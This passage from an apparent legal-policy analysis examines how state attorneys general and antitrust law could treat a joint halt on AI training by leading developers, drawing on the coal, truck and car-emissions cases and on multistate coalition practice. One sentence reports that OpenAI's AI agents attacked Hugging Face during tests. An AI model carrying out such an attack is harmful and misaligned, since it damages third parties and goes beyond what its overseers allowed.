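The firms asked Judge Jeremy Kernodle to dismiss the case, and on 1 August 2025 he refused to dismiss the antitrust claims. As ESG Dive reported, he had to assume at this stage that all of the states' allegations were true.

The signs of an agreement that Kernodle accepted matter a great deal for AI developers. The firms had joined climate groups in the same period and had publicly promised to use their influence as shareholders to cut emissions. They had also spoken to coal companies' managers and voted similarly on what those companies should disclose, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025). Kernodle treated this as parallel conduct. One of the plus factors he found was the firms' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change", as quoted in the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v.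 BlackRock, Inc*.

The phrase is very useful to lawyers for the *Buist* plaintiffs. If a common moral purpose helps to prove an agreement, then warnings about dangerous AI from a group of chief executives are some evidence that they conspired. The reasoning is questionable, though. A firm that sincerely believes in a danger has its own reason to act, whatever its rivals do, so a shared belief fits independent decisions just as well as a conspiracy. Kernodle is also only one trial judge, and courts in California don't have to follow him.

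The investment firms had gone further than the AI companies had by September 2026. The firms had joined organisations whose members committed to particular kinds of action and had then cast votes, while the AI developers had only endorsed an aim. A developer that joined a body whose members promised to limit training would be much closer to the investment firms' position.

The states also alleged measurable harm, claiming that coal output fell and prices rose in certain markets between 2019 and 2022. Kernodle found that sufficient at that stage. At trial, the states would have to separate the firms' influence from other factors, including competition from natural gas and the pandemic.

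Accounts differ on whether the states' parallel claims under their own antitrust laws survived the ruling. The Climate Litigation Database lists them as dismissed, but A&O Shearman reports that all the antitrust claims survived. The Texas Attorney General's Office likewise announced in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Scores Major Win* (2025) that the case would continue under Texas antitrust law. Kernodle dismissed some consumer protection claims and allowed others, under which several states accused BlackRock of misleading people about funds that it didn't market as climate-conscious.

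Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, welcomed the decision and told Texas that the department was "proud to stand with you" (MLex, *DOJ's Slater lauds denial of BlackRock's move to dismiss*, 2025). She later supported the Banks-Schiff bill. An official can evidently favour a suit against coordination on climate and still want to protect coordination on AI security, especially if Congress has set the conditions.

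#### Vanguard settles

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million. ESG Dive reported that it also agreed to give investors in its funds more say over how it votes their shares, and to keep its US businesses out of groups with climate-focused investment aims. It promised not to use the threat of selling shares to change how companies behave (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026)). According to JD Supra's *Vanguard Settles Multi-State ESG Antitrust Lawsuit for $29.5M*, the firm admitted no wrongdoing and settled only to avoid the burden and cost of litigation.

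The two sides describe the settlement very differently. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Forces Wall Street Giant to Pay $29.5 Million* (2026) presents it as a way to stop Vanguard from sacrificing profits to "environmental ideology". Ropes & Gray's *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026) argues that Vanguard's commitments largely restate what the industry already did. Both could be right, because a company can give up very little in practice and still become much less willing to join the next coordinated effort. An attorney general who opposes joint halts might value that reluctance more than the money.

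BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the suit. BlackRock called it "an absurd theory that coal companies conspired with their shareholders to reduce coal production", as quoted in ESG Today's *Vanguard Pays $29.5 Million to Settle Multi-State Anti-ESG Lawsuit*. State Street called the suit baseless. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no trial or settlement with either firm.

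The election of Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, to succeed Ken Paxton as Texas attorney general may bring the next change in the coal case, which Paxton had led. On 4 December, Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues (2026) reported in *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* that Johnson intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits and has signalled that he won't continue some of the more controversial ones. Neither man is reported to have dropped the coal case, and the other twelve states have claims of their own.

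### Nebraska and the Clean Truck Partnership

In July 2023, California's air regulator signed an agreement called the Clean Truck Partnership with the country's main makers of heavy trucks and engines and their trade association. California relaxed some of its pollution rules and promised the companies more time to prepare for new ones. In return, the companies promised to meet California's requirements for selling zero-emission trucks, even if a court later ruled that the state had no authority to impose them.

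Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, sued four of the truck makers (Daimler Truck, International, Paccar and Volvo) and the association in November 2024. He filed in a state court under Nebraska's antitrust and consumer protection laws. He argued that the companies had agreed among themselves to phase out diesel trucks and that this would raise costs for Nebraskans. California's regulator, which had negotiated the deal, wanted the companies to keep to it.

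The weak point in the partnership was the promise to obey the rules even if they proved invalid. A company that follows a regulation is doing what the law requires, but if the regulation is struck down and the company still can't sell a diesel truck because of what it signed, the restriction comes from the agreement. AI developers could make the same mistake if a state passed a law requiring them to pause and they all promised to keep pausing even if the courts struck it down. That would turn a legal duty into something close to Form B, the signed promise to halt.

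The FTC opened its own investigation and closed it in August 2025. The four truck makers and the association assured the commission in writing that they regarded the partnership as unenforceable and would avoid similar agreements in future. Nobody paid a fine, and no court appears to have decided Nebraska's claim that the partnership was an illegal agreement.

The truck makers gave those assurances willingly. In the same week, they asked a federal court in Sacramento to free them from the partnership and California's rules, and the Justice Department joined the case on their side. Congress had already cancelled the federal permission the rules depended on. In October 2025 California sued the companies in state court for abandoning their promises, and a few days later the federal judge temporarily barred California from enforcing the partnership.

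An antitrust investigation can therefore be convenient for the companies involved. One of four developers in a joint halt might regret joining, perhaps because a company outside the agreement was catching up. Breaking its promise would look bad, but an attorney general's subpoena would give it a respectable reason to leave.

### The emissions deal of 2019

The Justice Department had tried something similar before. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut emissions from their new cars by about 3.7 per cent a year from 2022 to 2026. President Obama's standards were somewhat stricter, but the Trump administration planned to freeze them, so the four companies were promising cleaner cars than federal law would soon require.

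President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter in August. The Antitrust Division then wrote to the four companies to ask whether they had illegally agreed with one another. Makan Delrahim, who ran the division, argued in USA Today that a popular goal couldn't justify collusion, essentially the lesson of the engineers' case. Governor Newsom accused the administration of trying to bully the companies, and Democrats in the House of Representatives began asking whether the inquiry was political.

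The department closed the investigation in February 2020 without taking action. In June, John Elias, a career lawyer in the Antitrust Division, told a House committee that political appointees had ordered the investigation the day after the president's tweets. The department denied acting improperly.

The inquiry had two clear weaknesses. Each company had dealt with California, and the companies could describe their joint discussions with a regulator as petitioning the government, which antitrust law protects. They had also promised to improve their cars. An enforcer could have argued that customers would pay more for features they hadn't asked for, but an agreement to improve a product is harder to condemn than one to make it worse. The department closed the inquiry without publishing detailed reasons, so its decision is weak evidence of how a court would have ruled.

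In August 2020, California structured the deal more carefully, signing separate agreements with the four companies and with Volvo so that each company owed its promises to the state, not to its rivals. AI developers that wanted to slow down could copy that structure if they found a willing state, but they would still face the same *Interstate Circuit* objection as developers that signed separate contracts with an auditor.

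### How closely the four cases resemble a joint halt

The table compares the four disputes with Form B. The entries on harm describe what the accusers alleged or could have alleged, since nobody has proved any of it at trial.

| | Were the accused direct rivals? | What did they allegedly restrain? | Public purpose | Government involvement | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smog cases | Yes | Pollution-control technology | None for the delay | Federal officials had encouraged joint research | Particular devices allegedly delayed by a year or more |
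| Texas v. BlackRock | As fund managers, but they don't mine coal | Coal output | Slowing climate change | None | Lower output and higher prices from 2019 to 2022 |
| Clean Truck Partnership | Yes | Future sales of diesel trucks | Cleaner air and slowing climate change | California negotiated and signed it | Mostly predictions |
| 2019 emissions deal | Yes | Car design, through an emissions limit | Cleaner air and slowing climate change | California negotiated it | Possibly higher car prices |
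| Form B | Yes | Training and release of stronger models | Preventing AI disasters | None | Models that might have existed |

The smog cases most closely resemble a joint halt, because in both, the companies that control most of a market agree not to outdo one another technically. The 1969 complaint covered research as well as installation, so the Justice Department evidently thought that Section 1 could apply to a slowdown in research. But its theory was never tested, and Judge Curtis approved the decree partly because informed people disagreed about whether the government would win.

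The two cases differ in purpose. The car makers allegedly delayed a technology that would have protected people, whereas the AI developers would be delaying a product because it might hurt people. In 1969 the states did not have to choose between competition and public health, because more competition would have meant cleaner cars sooner. An attorney general who challenged a joint halt would be asking a judge to speed up the development of a product that its own makers considered dangerous.

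Under the engineers' case, that difference shouldn't affect whether the halt is illegal. But it could easily affect whether a judge grants a preliminary injunction, because a judge might worry that resuming AI development could cause a catastrophe, and few judges in 1969 would have had that worry about cleaner cars.

The contrast is also incomplete, because a new model may make fewer dangerous mistakes or be harder to misuse than the one it replaces, and a six-month halt would delay those improvements too. The developers could reduce this problem by exempting safety fixes to existing models. If they didn't, a state could present the halt as a delay of safety technology, and the smog cases would resemble it much more closely.

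The coal case is a closer parallel in purpose. The investment firms had, or at least said they had, a sincere public aim, and the states answered that Congress hadn't authorised private companies to pursue it together. In one respect, the coal theory is harder to prove than a case against Form B, because the states have to explain how fund managers controlled mining companies' output. BlackRock ridicules that step. Four AI developers that signed a halt would be restricting their own products, so the states wouldn't have to explain how they controlled another company's output.

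Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the basis for the more novel claims in the coal case, would rarely apply to a joint halt. It might apply if Google, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, used that investment to press Anthropic to slow down. A state could then make the argument Texas made in the coal case.

The truck case and the 2019 inquiry have little bearing on Form B, because California was a party to both deals. They are more relevant to Form C, the state-supervised halt, and should worry anyone planning one. Federal antitrust officials investigated both arrangements even though the largest state had openly negotiated them. The partnership with the truck makers collapsed within about two years, without any court ruling that it had violated antitrust law.

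The states' evidence of harm was better in the smog cases than it would be for AI. They alleged that the crankcase device was already available, that some manufacturers were ready to install it, and that installation was delayed only on cars sold outside California. California therefore served as a comparison, much as insurers outside Indiana did in the dentists' case. Coal has market prices and production figures, but a state challenging a halt on AI training would have neither that kind of data nor a comparison like California.

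Europe, unlike the United States, has produced a finding that competitors broke the law by holding back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission found that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million but spared Daimler, which had revealed the arrangement. The commission didn't object to all of the companies' technical cooperation. Its decision has no authority in an American court, and once again the delayed technology would have protected the public. But the commission found a violation without needing an agreement on prices or sales, so a state attorney general making the same argument about AI could cite at least one completed case.

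## How multistate coalitions investigate, sue and settle

Attorneys general usually bring national antitrust cases together. Thirteen states sued the index fund managers over coal, and eighteen took part in the smog case against the car makers. States in a multistate coalition share the work, but each attorney general controls their own state's claims. Sharing the work lets them bring cases that few could afford alone. Coordinating also takes time, which is a problem if a halt in AI development lasts only six months.

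### From the first subpoena to the complaint

Most coalitions start with staff lawyers comparing notes on weekly calls and at conferences, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies. A news story, a whistleblower or a run of complaints then prompts a formal inquiry. Sometimes one state starts alone and invites others once it suspects a national problem. If four developers publicly announced Form B, the signed promise to halt, that would probably be enough to prompt an inquiry.

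One or more attorneys general then take the lead. As Myers explained in *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2018), a lead state sends the company a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, which is an order to produce evidence before any lawsuit. The state also tells the company that other interested states will see its response. Large groups choose an executive committee to run the investigation. If the Justice Department is also investigating, the committee deals with it on behalf of all the states, according to *The U.S. Department of Justice Antitrust Division and State Attorneys General* (Shaw, 2019).

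The department generally can't show a state the documents it has collected unless the company that produced them consents and the state signs a confidentiality agreement. Shaw, who managed the department's relations with the states, notes that companies usually have a reason to consent, because they want to avoid overlapping investigations. As a lawsuit approaches, the states and the department typically sign a "common interest agreement", which lets them exchange draft complaints while keeping them from the defendants.

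Confidentiality would be unusually hard to arrange in a case about a halt. The documents might include tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, along with each developer's plans for its next system. Public-records laws vary widely between states, and Troutman Pepper Locke advises companies to assume that some of what they hand over will become public. The developers would therefore have good reason to bargain hard over confidentiality terms. State officials quoted in Kelley Drye's *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023* said multistate investigations are slow partly because of long negotiations over confidentiality and disagreements among the states.

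Coalitions split the cost of a case, and a state can appoint another state's staff lawyers as its own assistant attorneys general. Sharing experts would help in a case over a halt, because every state would need the same estimate of how good AI models would have been without the halt. States can also borrow from funds set aside in earlier settlements. One fund began with $15 million from a national mortgage settlement, and states repay it out of what they recover, according to the law firm Kelley Drye.

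An attorney general can also hire private lawyers, as Texas did for a case against Google over advertising technology. But a state can't use lawyers who work for a percentage of the award to bring a claim under section 15c, the 1976 statute on damages for residents.

The states usually file one complaint, with shared federal claims and separate counts under each state's law. In a case over Form B, every state could rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act. California could add a Cartwright Act count that covered the tutoring app's customers, while Texas could add a count under its own statute that excluded them. A federal judge can hear all the claims together, though California might sue separately in its own courts to keep its easier pleading rule.

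A state can leave a coalition at any time, and a state that settles gives up only its own claims. Some investigations end without a lawsuit because the company signs an assurance that it will change its conduct. That could be the quickest way to end a joint halt, since the states would get most of what they wanted from an injunction without proving anything. A settlement that included money would take longer, because the states would have to divide the money. Mondaq reports that attorneys general have complained that executive committees sometimes divide it unfairly.

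### The National Association of Attorneys General

The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), whose members are the 56 state and territory attorneys general and their staff, helps states coordinate but doesn't control their cases. It is never a party to a lawsuit, and the officials quoted by Kelley Drye said that in consumer protection cases it has no say over whom the states investigate or how they settle.

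NAAG set up a Multistate Antitrust Task Force in 1983, in which staff lawyers from all the states plan investigations and lawsuits. Gwendolyn Cooley, a former chair of the task force, told the Federalist Society that about 270 lawyers nationwide do this work. That is fewer than five for each attorney general, and their work includes hospital mergers and rigged bids for public contracts.

The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) endorses legislation only if at least 36 attorneys general from both parties approve. The 26 who urged Congress not to shield the leading AI companies from competition would be too few. Some attorneys general had left NAAG by the end of 2022, and it responded to demands for change by alternating its presidency between the parties.

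### The State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act

When similar lawsuits are pending in several federal courts, a panel of judges can send them all to one judge for pretrial work. In 2020 sixteen states and Puerto Rico sued Google in Texas over its advertising business. The panel moved their case to New York the next year and grouped it with about twenty others, according to Regulatory Oversight (2023), a legal blog. The panel could not have done this to a Justice Department civil suit for an antitrust injunction.

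Congress ended this practice with the State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act, which became law on 29 December 2022 (White & Case's *New Year, New Venue Law*). In June 2023 the panel decided that the act also covered pending cases, so the states' suit against Google could no longer stay grouped with the other cases (A&O Shearman's *State Antitrust Enforcement Actions Exempt From Multi-District Litigations*).

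The U.S. Department of Justice had supported the State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act, arguing that it would respect the states' sovereignty and make their enforcement more efficient. The burden falls mainly on defendants, who may have to fight over the same evidence in two courts and could receive conflicting rulings. PYMNTS's *The State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act* (2025) found that attorneys general had used the act moderately, avoiding both extremes discussed when Congress was considering it.

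The act matters for a joint halt because most of the likely defendants are based in California, where a federal court is already hearing *Buist*, the subscribers' class action. Under the old rules, the panel could have sent a suit by Texas or New York to the judge in that case. The states might then have had to coordinate with the subscribers' lawyers and wait for rulings on a weaker complaint. Now a coalition could file in eastern Texas, where Judge Kernodle, in the coal case, accepted a shared moral aim as a sign of conspiracy.

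The developers could still ask the judge in Texas to move the case to California for the convenience of witnesses, because the act restricts only the panel. Google asked for this in the advertising case in 2021, and the judge refused. The four developers would have a reasonable argument if they had met in San Francisco and nearly all the witnesses lived there. A state would answer that its subscribers live elsewhere and that most of the evidence is electronic.

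### Coalitions that rejected a federal settlement

The Justice Department can't settle a state's claims without the state's consent, and coalitions have split over its settlements.

| Case | Accepted the federal settlement | Continued without the department | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 9 states | 9 states and the District of Columbia | The judge upheld the settlement in 2002 with some revisions |
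| T-Mobile and Sprint | 5 states | 14, led by New York and California | The states lost in February 2020 |
| Live Nation | 6 states | 33 states and the District of Columbia | The states won a jury verdict in April 2026; the judge has yet to decide on remedies |

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued Microsoft in 1998 for abusing its monopoly in operating systems, and the court combined their case with the Justice Department's. South Carolina soon dropped out, and New Mexico settled early. When the department settled in 2001, nine of the other eighteen states accepted the settlement and nine objected. Those that objected got their own trial on remedies, but Myers reports that the judge adopted only some revisions from their proposals. Massachusetts appealed and lost in 2004.

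In the T-Mobile case, the Justice Department allowed the merger on condition that the companies sell part of Sprint's business to Dish Network, which would build a new phone network. The states that sued doubted that Dish could or would build it. Several of these states left the coalition before the trial in exchange for local benefits. T-Mobile promised Texas that it wouldn't raise prices there for five years, and Dish promised to put the headquarters of its wireless business in Colorado. AI developers could make similar offers, because many states want data centres. A promise of jobs might persuade an attorney general to settle, even though it wouldn't help subscribers who are waiting for a better model.

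The states did much better against Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. They sued it jointly with the Justice Department in May 2024, and the department settled about a week into the trial in March 2026. Officials had hoped that at least ten states would join the settlement, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The states that refused finished the trial, and the jury found for them on every federal and state claim, with an overcharge of $1.72 a ticket. Live Nation estimated that total damages would be less than $150 million before trebling, according to Paul, Weiss' *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict* (2026).

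The verdict could still be overturned. *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) reported on 24 November that the judge had not ruled on Live Nation's requests to throw it out or order a new trial. A trial on whether to break up the company could begin in February 2027, and appeals could continue into 2028. The judge must also decide whether the department's settlement is in the public interest. In October, Live Nation disclosed that it had been in contact with the White House before the settlement, including a call between President Trump and its chief executive. The states have asked the judge to examine those talks.

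Live Nation is encouraging for a coalition challenging a joint halt, but the states in that case had two advantages. They had been preparing it with the Justice Department for almost two years when the department settled, and their economist could work from actual ticket prices. If federal lawyers settled with the four developers within weeks, the states would have to build most of the case themselves.

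A broadcasting merger shows how fast a coalition can act without the Justice Department. On 18 March 2026, eight states sued to stop Nexstar from combining with Tegna, another owner of television stations. The department closed its investigation without asking for any changes. On 17 April a federal judge in California ordered Nexstar to run Tegna as an independent business until the case ends, according to Paul, Weiss. If a coalition sued at the start of a six-month AI halt and also won an order in 30 days, it could prevent most of the halt. But judges would probably need longer to consider the first request to stop an AI safety agreement, because they have decided many requests to stop mergers.

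### Partisan and bipartisan coalitions

In *Litigating State Interests* (2015), Margaret Lemos and Kevin Quinn studied party loyalty among attorneys general using the briefs that states filed in other parties' Supreme Court cases from the 1979 to 2013 terms. For about the first twenty years, the attorneys general who signed a brief together looked much like a random sample of those in office. After 2000 the groups became more partisan, especially among Republicans. States filed opposing briefs in only about 6 per cent of cases, but when they did, they tended to divide by party.

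Those findings are a weak guide to antitrust enforcement because signing a brief takes far less work and money than suing a large company for years, and the data end more than a decade ago.

*2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) reports that Democratic attorneys general had filed more than 60 suits against the Trump administration by mid-November 2025. But in the same year, 44 attorneys general signed a letter to technology companies about children's safety, 47 signed one about deepfake pornography, and 42 signed one demanding safety tests for chatbots. A bipartisan group of 36 also opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. These numbers suggest that attorneys general cooperate more easily against companies than over federal policy. However, the figures cover only notable events, so they can't show what share of all coalitions is bipartisan.

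NAAG's database of multistate settlements covers more cases but has a different gap. According to NAAG, it includes civil cases that two or more attorneys general resolved through a settlement or something similar, and it leaves out informal investigations. A coalition that broke up over politics before settling anything wouldn't appear, so the data makes cooperation look more successful than it is.

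All five attorneys general who accepted the T-Mobile merger settlement were Republicans, and the fourteen who went to trial were Democrats. In 2026, though, the Republican attorneys general of Texas and Tennessee stayed in the Live Nation concert case after a Republican administration had settled it. After the states won at trial, Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti said a breakup was "absolutely on the table" (Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti and Coalition of States Win Trial Against Live Nation* (2026)).

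In *Antitrust finding smoother path to state attorneys general's offices*, Fortes and Eichelberger (2026) point out that attorneys general from the president's party are likely to feel pressure to follow the White House, but that most also answer to their own voters. Elizabeth Odette, who chairs NAAG's antitrust task force, told them she couldn't predict which states would stay in a case.

### Joint work on AI companies

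On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a multistate investigation. According to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026), the subpoena covered records about advertising, efforts to keep people using ChatGPT, consumer and health data, the treatment of children and older people, and OpenAI's models and internal policies.

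New York and Colorado are among the states leading a multistate investigation of OpenAI (ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*). The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) puts the coalition at 42 attorneys general, though other news reports mention no number. OpenAI said it was cooperating. Florida had sued the company on its own earlier that month, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks.

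None of the reported subjects concerns competition. Still, lawyers who have spent months reading OpenAI's files would have a head start in an antitrust case. Whether they could reuse the documents would depend on their confidentiality agreements and each state's law, but they could always send a new subpoena. They would have to start from scratch with the other three developers. Fortune noted that OpenAI was preparing to go public when the subpoena arrived. A company in that position has a strong reason to end an investigation and might want to settle quickly.

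In August a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, demanding that the company stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run them safely. Alabama, a member of the coalition, then issued its own subpoena under consumer protection law (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). An attorney general can, without contradiction, tell one company to stop a dangerous test and sue four companies for agreeing to a joint halt, but the developers would certainly quote the letter in their defence.

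States also work with AI companies. In November 2025 North Carolina's Jeff Jackson, a Democrat, and Utah's Derek Brown, a Republican, announced a task force with OpenAI, Microsoft and the Attorney General Alliance, another association of attorneys general. Regulatory Oversight describes plans for technical safeguards, particularly for children, and a standing forum for the participants. Because the developers are partners in the task force, it adds little to the states' ability to sue them. But it could give attorneys general early warning of a halt if the companies mentioned one there.

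A coalition would probably have the legal power and trial experience to challenge a joint halt, but it might not have enough people or time. Odette said not every attorney general's office can respond quickly, and the Live Nation case took nearly two years from complaint to verdict. A few well-staffed states could act sooner than 42, as Nexstar's opponents did. They could ask for a preliminary injunction while other states decided whether to join or claim damages later.

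## How attorneys general could divide over a joint halt

An attorney general asked to join a suit against a joint halt might refuse for lack of staff, or because AI seems dangerous and a pause seems wise. But an attorney general who wants AI to slow down could still object to competitors arranging it among themselves. An attorney general's response to Form B, the signed promise to halt, would depend on their opinions about both slowing AI and letting competitors agree to do it.

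| Should AI slow down? | May companies agree on it privately? | Likely response to Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Defend the halt, or at least leave it alone |
| Yes | No | Ask for a law instead, and perhaps sue over the agreement |
| No | No | Sue to end the halt |
| No | Yes | Leave it alone as a business decision |

No attorney general appears to have said publicly how they would treat a joint halt. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from letters and lawsuits about other issues.

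### The letter of 23 September 2026

Eleven days after Amodei's essay, 26 attorneys general wrote to the leaders of Congress asking them to regulate AI immediately. New York's Letitia James led the group, which came from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. The group was bipartisan because Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond, a Republican, signed.

The signatories seem to want AI development to slow down. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists "international cooperation to pace AI advancement" among their demands, along with preventing harmful superintelligence. They also want expert federal oversight of safety testing, government investigations of AI incidents, and safety decisions made by people who don't have to maximise profit.

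In all of this, the attorneys general are asking for public law. Oregon's Dan Rayfield complained that AI companies are "largely policing themselves", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026), Keith Ellison compared AI with aircraft and aspirin, which the government already regulates. A private pact to halt would be self-policing, so neither remark suggests that Rayfield or Ellison would defend one.

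The letter also asks for safeguards against anticompetitive behaviour, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). The Illinois summary omits that request, so it may have been a minor point for some signatories. Still, people who wanted to protect a pact between competitors would be unlikely to have included it.

A defender of joint halts could find some support in the letter's reasoning. The attorneys general wrote that the laboratories might be able to prevent harm on their own, but that "their incentives make it unlikely" they would do so quickly or well enough. Much of that incentive comes from competition, which a joint halt is meant to ease. Connecticut's William Tong called the situation an "existential crisis" and accused President Trump of inaction. Someone who agrees with Tong and expects no help from Washington might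 prefer a private pact to no action. The letter neither endorses nor rules out such a pact.

### Republican attorneys general and federal preemption

Fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, signed the August letter to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. They included Ken Paxton of Texas, according to WBAP's *Texas AG Ken Paxton Joins Coalition Pressing OpenAI Over Security Incident* (2026). Only Drummond signed both letters, so 40 attorneys general signed at least one.

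Asking one company to stop certain tests and keep its records is much narrower than asking the industry to slow down. But none of the fifteen appears to have argued that AI as a whole should continue at full speed. President Trump and federal officials have come much closer to that view, and a Republican attorney general might adopt it under pressure from the White House.

Attorneys general of both parties agree more clearly on protecting their own powers. The September letter opposes any federal law that would override state AI laws. New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah led the 36 attorneys general who opposed a federal ban on such laws in 2025, a group that included those of Idaho, Louisiana, Mississippi and South Carolina (NAAG, 2025). Many of these officials would probably resist a federal antitrust exemption that blocked state claims, even if they supported the halt it protected.

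Some attorneys general would be willing to bargain. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, Colorado's attorney general accepted that Congress could override state AI regulation if the federal rules were strong and states could enforce them. An antitrust exemption for a halt might win over officials like Weiser if it let states inspect the test results and sue companies that broke the conditions. The Senate's July bill offers states little of that power, because developers would notify only the Justice Department.

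### Texas v. OpenAI

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October 2026 in a state court in Collin County. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton accuses the company of deceiving and harming Texans. His office alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted to it. The office blames the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". News coverage mentions no antitrust claim.

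Paxton wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to appoint an evaluator who would have to approve every new OpenAI model. If the judge agreed, OpenAI might release models more slowly than its rivals. The delay would come from a court order against one company, so it wouldn't require an agreement between competitors.

Paxton may have sued because he wants AI to slow down under public control, or only because he wants to restrain OpenAI. Klibanoff notes that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok, his company's chatbot, while California had opened an investigation into the sexual deepfakes people made with it. These facts are a reason not to infer a general theory of AI policy from the claims against OpenAI, though the claims may still be true.

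Suppose Texas later sued OpenAI and three other developers for agreeing to halt. OpenAI would quote what Texas's earlier complaint said about an arms race. That wouldn't defeat the antitrust claim, because under National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, the danger of a product doesn't excuse an agreement to withhold it. The quotation could matter more if Texas asked for a preliminary injunction, when the judge would consider the public interest. Texas would be arguing that the public couldn't wait six months for a new OpenAI model, after telling another court that no OpenAI model should be released without an outsider's approval.

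### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa (Bird's office), Kansas, Ohio and Texas (Paxton's), all previously held by Republicans. Alaska's incoming Democratic governor has also chosen a new attorney general. NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026) reports that most states will soon have a Democrat in the post.

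The election probably increased the number of attorneys general who want AI regulated, since nearly all the signatories of the September letter are Democrats. That could make a suit over a joint halt less likely, but the election may also have increased the number who are willing to sue large technology companies. New York and California, for example, both signed the letter and led the case against the T-Mobile merger.

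The election results affect existing cases more directly. The incoming officials say they plan to review the cases they inherit, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Win Five GOP-Leaning Attorney General Offices, Shifting Legal Power* (2026). In Texas, Nathan Johnson could drop the OpenAI case, narrow it or pursue it with different aims after reviewing Paxton's lawsuits.

Developers couldn't rely on a friendly attorney general staying in office, either. If a halt began in March 2027, a state could sue for federal damages until at least March 2031, and the winners of the 2030 elections would have taken office by then.

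### What defending a halt would involve

The easiest way for an attorney general to support a halt is not to sue. NPR notes that attorneys general typically have "sweeping discretion" over which cases they bring or drop. But a decision not to sue does not stop other states, subscribers or the Justice Department from suing, and the same attorney general can reverse it. A signed release of the state's claims would be more durable, though it would cover only that state and would look odd if the developers had given nothing in return.

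#### Amicus briefs

An attorney general who wanted to do more could file an amicus brief, in which someone outside a case offers the court information or arguments. Federal appeals courts let a state file one without anyone's permission, but trial judges can decide whether to accept one.

A brief from twenty attorneys general supporting the halt would get attention, but it would help the developers least on whether the halt was illegal, since a trial judge can't ignore the engineers' case however many states dislike it. It would help more against a preliminary injunction. If Texas claimed that an injunction served the public, the twenty states could answer that it would make their own residents less safe. The supporting states still couldn't question witnesses, or appeal if the developers lost.

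#### Intervention

To get those rights, a supporting state would have to intervene, which means joining the case as a party. Federal rules require a judge to allow this if the state has an interest that the outcome could damage and nobody already in the case adequately represents that interest. The judge may also choose to let in a state that doesn't meet this test.

The state would say that it cares about its residents' safety, whereas the developers care about their profits and may give up. That is a reasonable argument that the developers would not represent the state adequately, but the state would find it harder to show that it has a sufficient legal interest in the case. It has an interest in its residents' safety, but no legal right to make four companies keep a promise they made to one another. A judge might also think the developers' lawyers could present the safety evidence well.

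Joining the case wouldn't give California control over it. In *Firefighters v. City of Cleveland* (1986), a union had intervened in a discrimination case and objected when the other parties settled. The Supreme Court held that they could settle without the union's consent. If the developers settled with Texas and abandoned the halt, California couldn't stop them.

California might not be able to appeal alone either. In *Diamond v. Charles* (1986), a doctor who had intervened to defend an Illinois abortion law appealed after the state gave up. The Supreme Court dismissed his appeal because the ruling hadn't injured him in a way that gave him standing. A state would have a better claim to standing, since it can sue over harm to its residents. But it would have to show that ending the halt threatened them with a real and fairly immediate injury, and a general fear of future AI systems might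 not be enough.

The Supreme Court is also unlikely to let a state that supports the halt sue the state that brought the antitrust case. The Court hears disputes between states, but in 2020 it refused to let Texas challenge how Pennsylvania and three other states ran their elections. It said Texas had no legally recognised interest in how another state conducts its elections. California would have a similar difficulty if it objected to how Texas enforces antitrust law.

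#### Supervised schemes and settlements

An attorney general could instead ask the state legislature to approve and supervise a halt. Only this method could make the halt lawful under federal antitrust law, through state-action immunity. But the attorney general can't create the scheme alone, and passing a law and hiring qualified supervisors could easily take longer than six months.

A settlement would be quicker. A state could sue the developers and then agree to let part of their plan continue, such as sharing test results and pausing work on a model after it fails a safety test. The settlement would protect the developers from that state's claims as far as its terms allowed.

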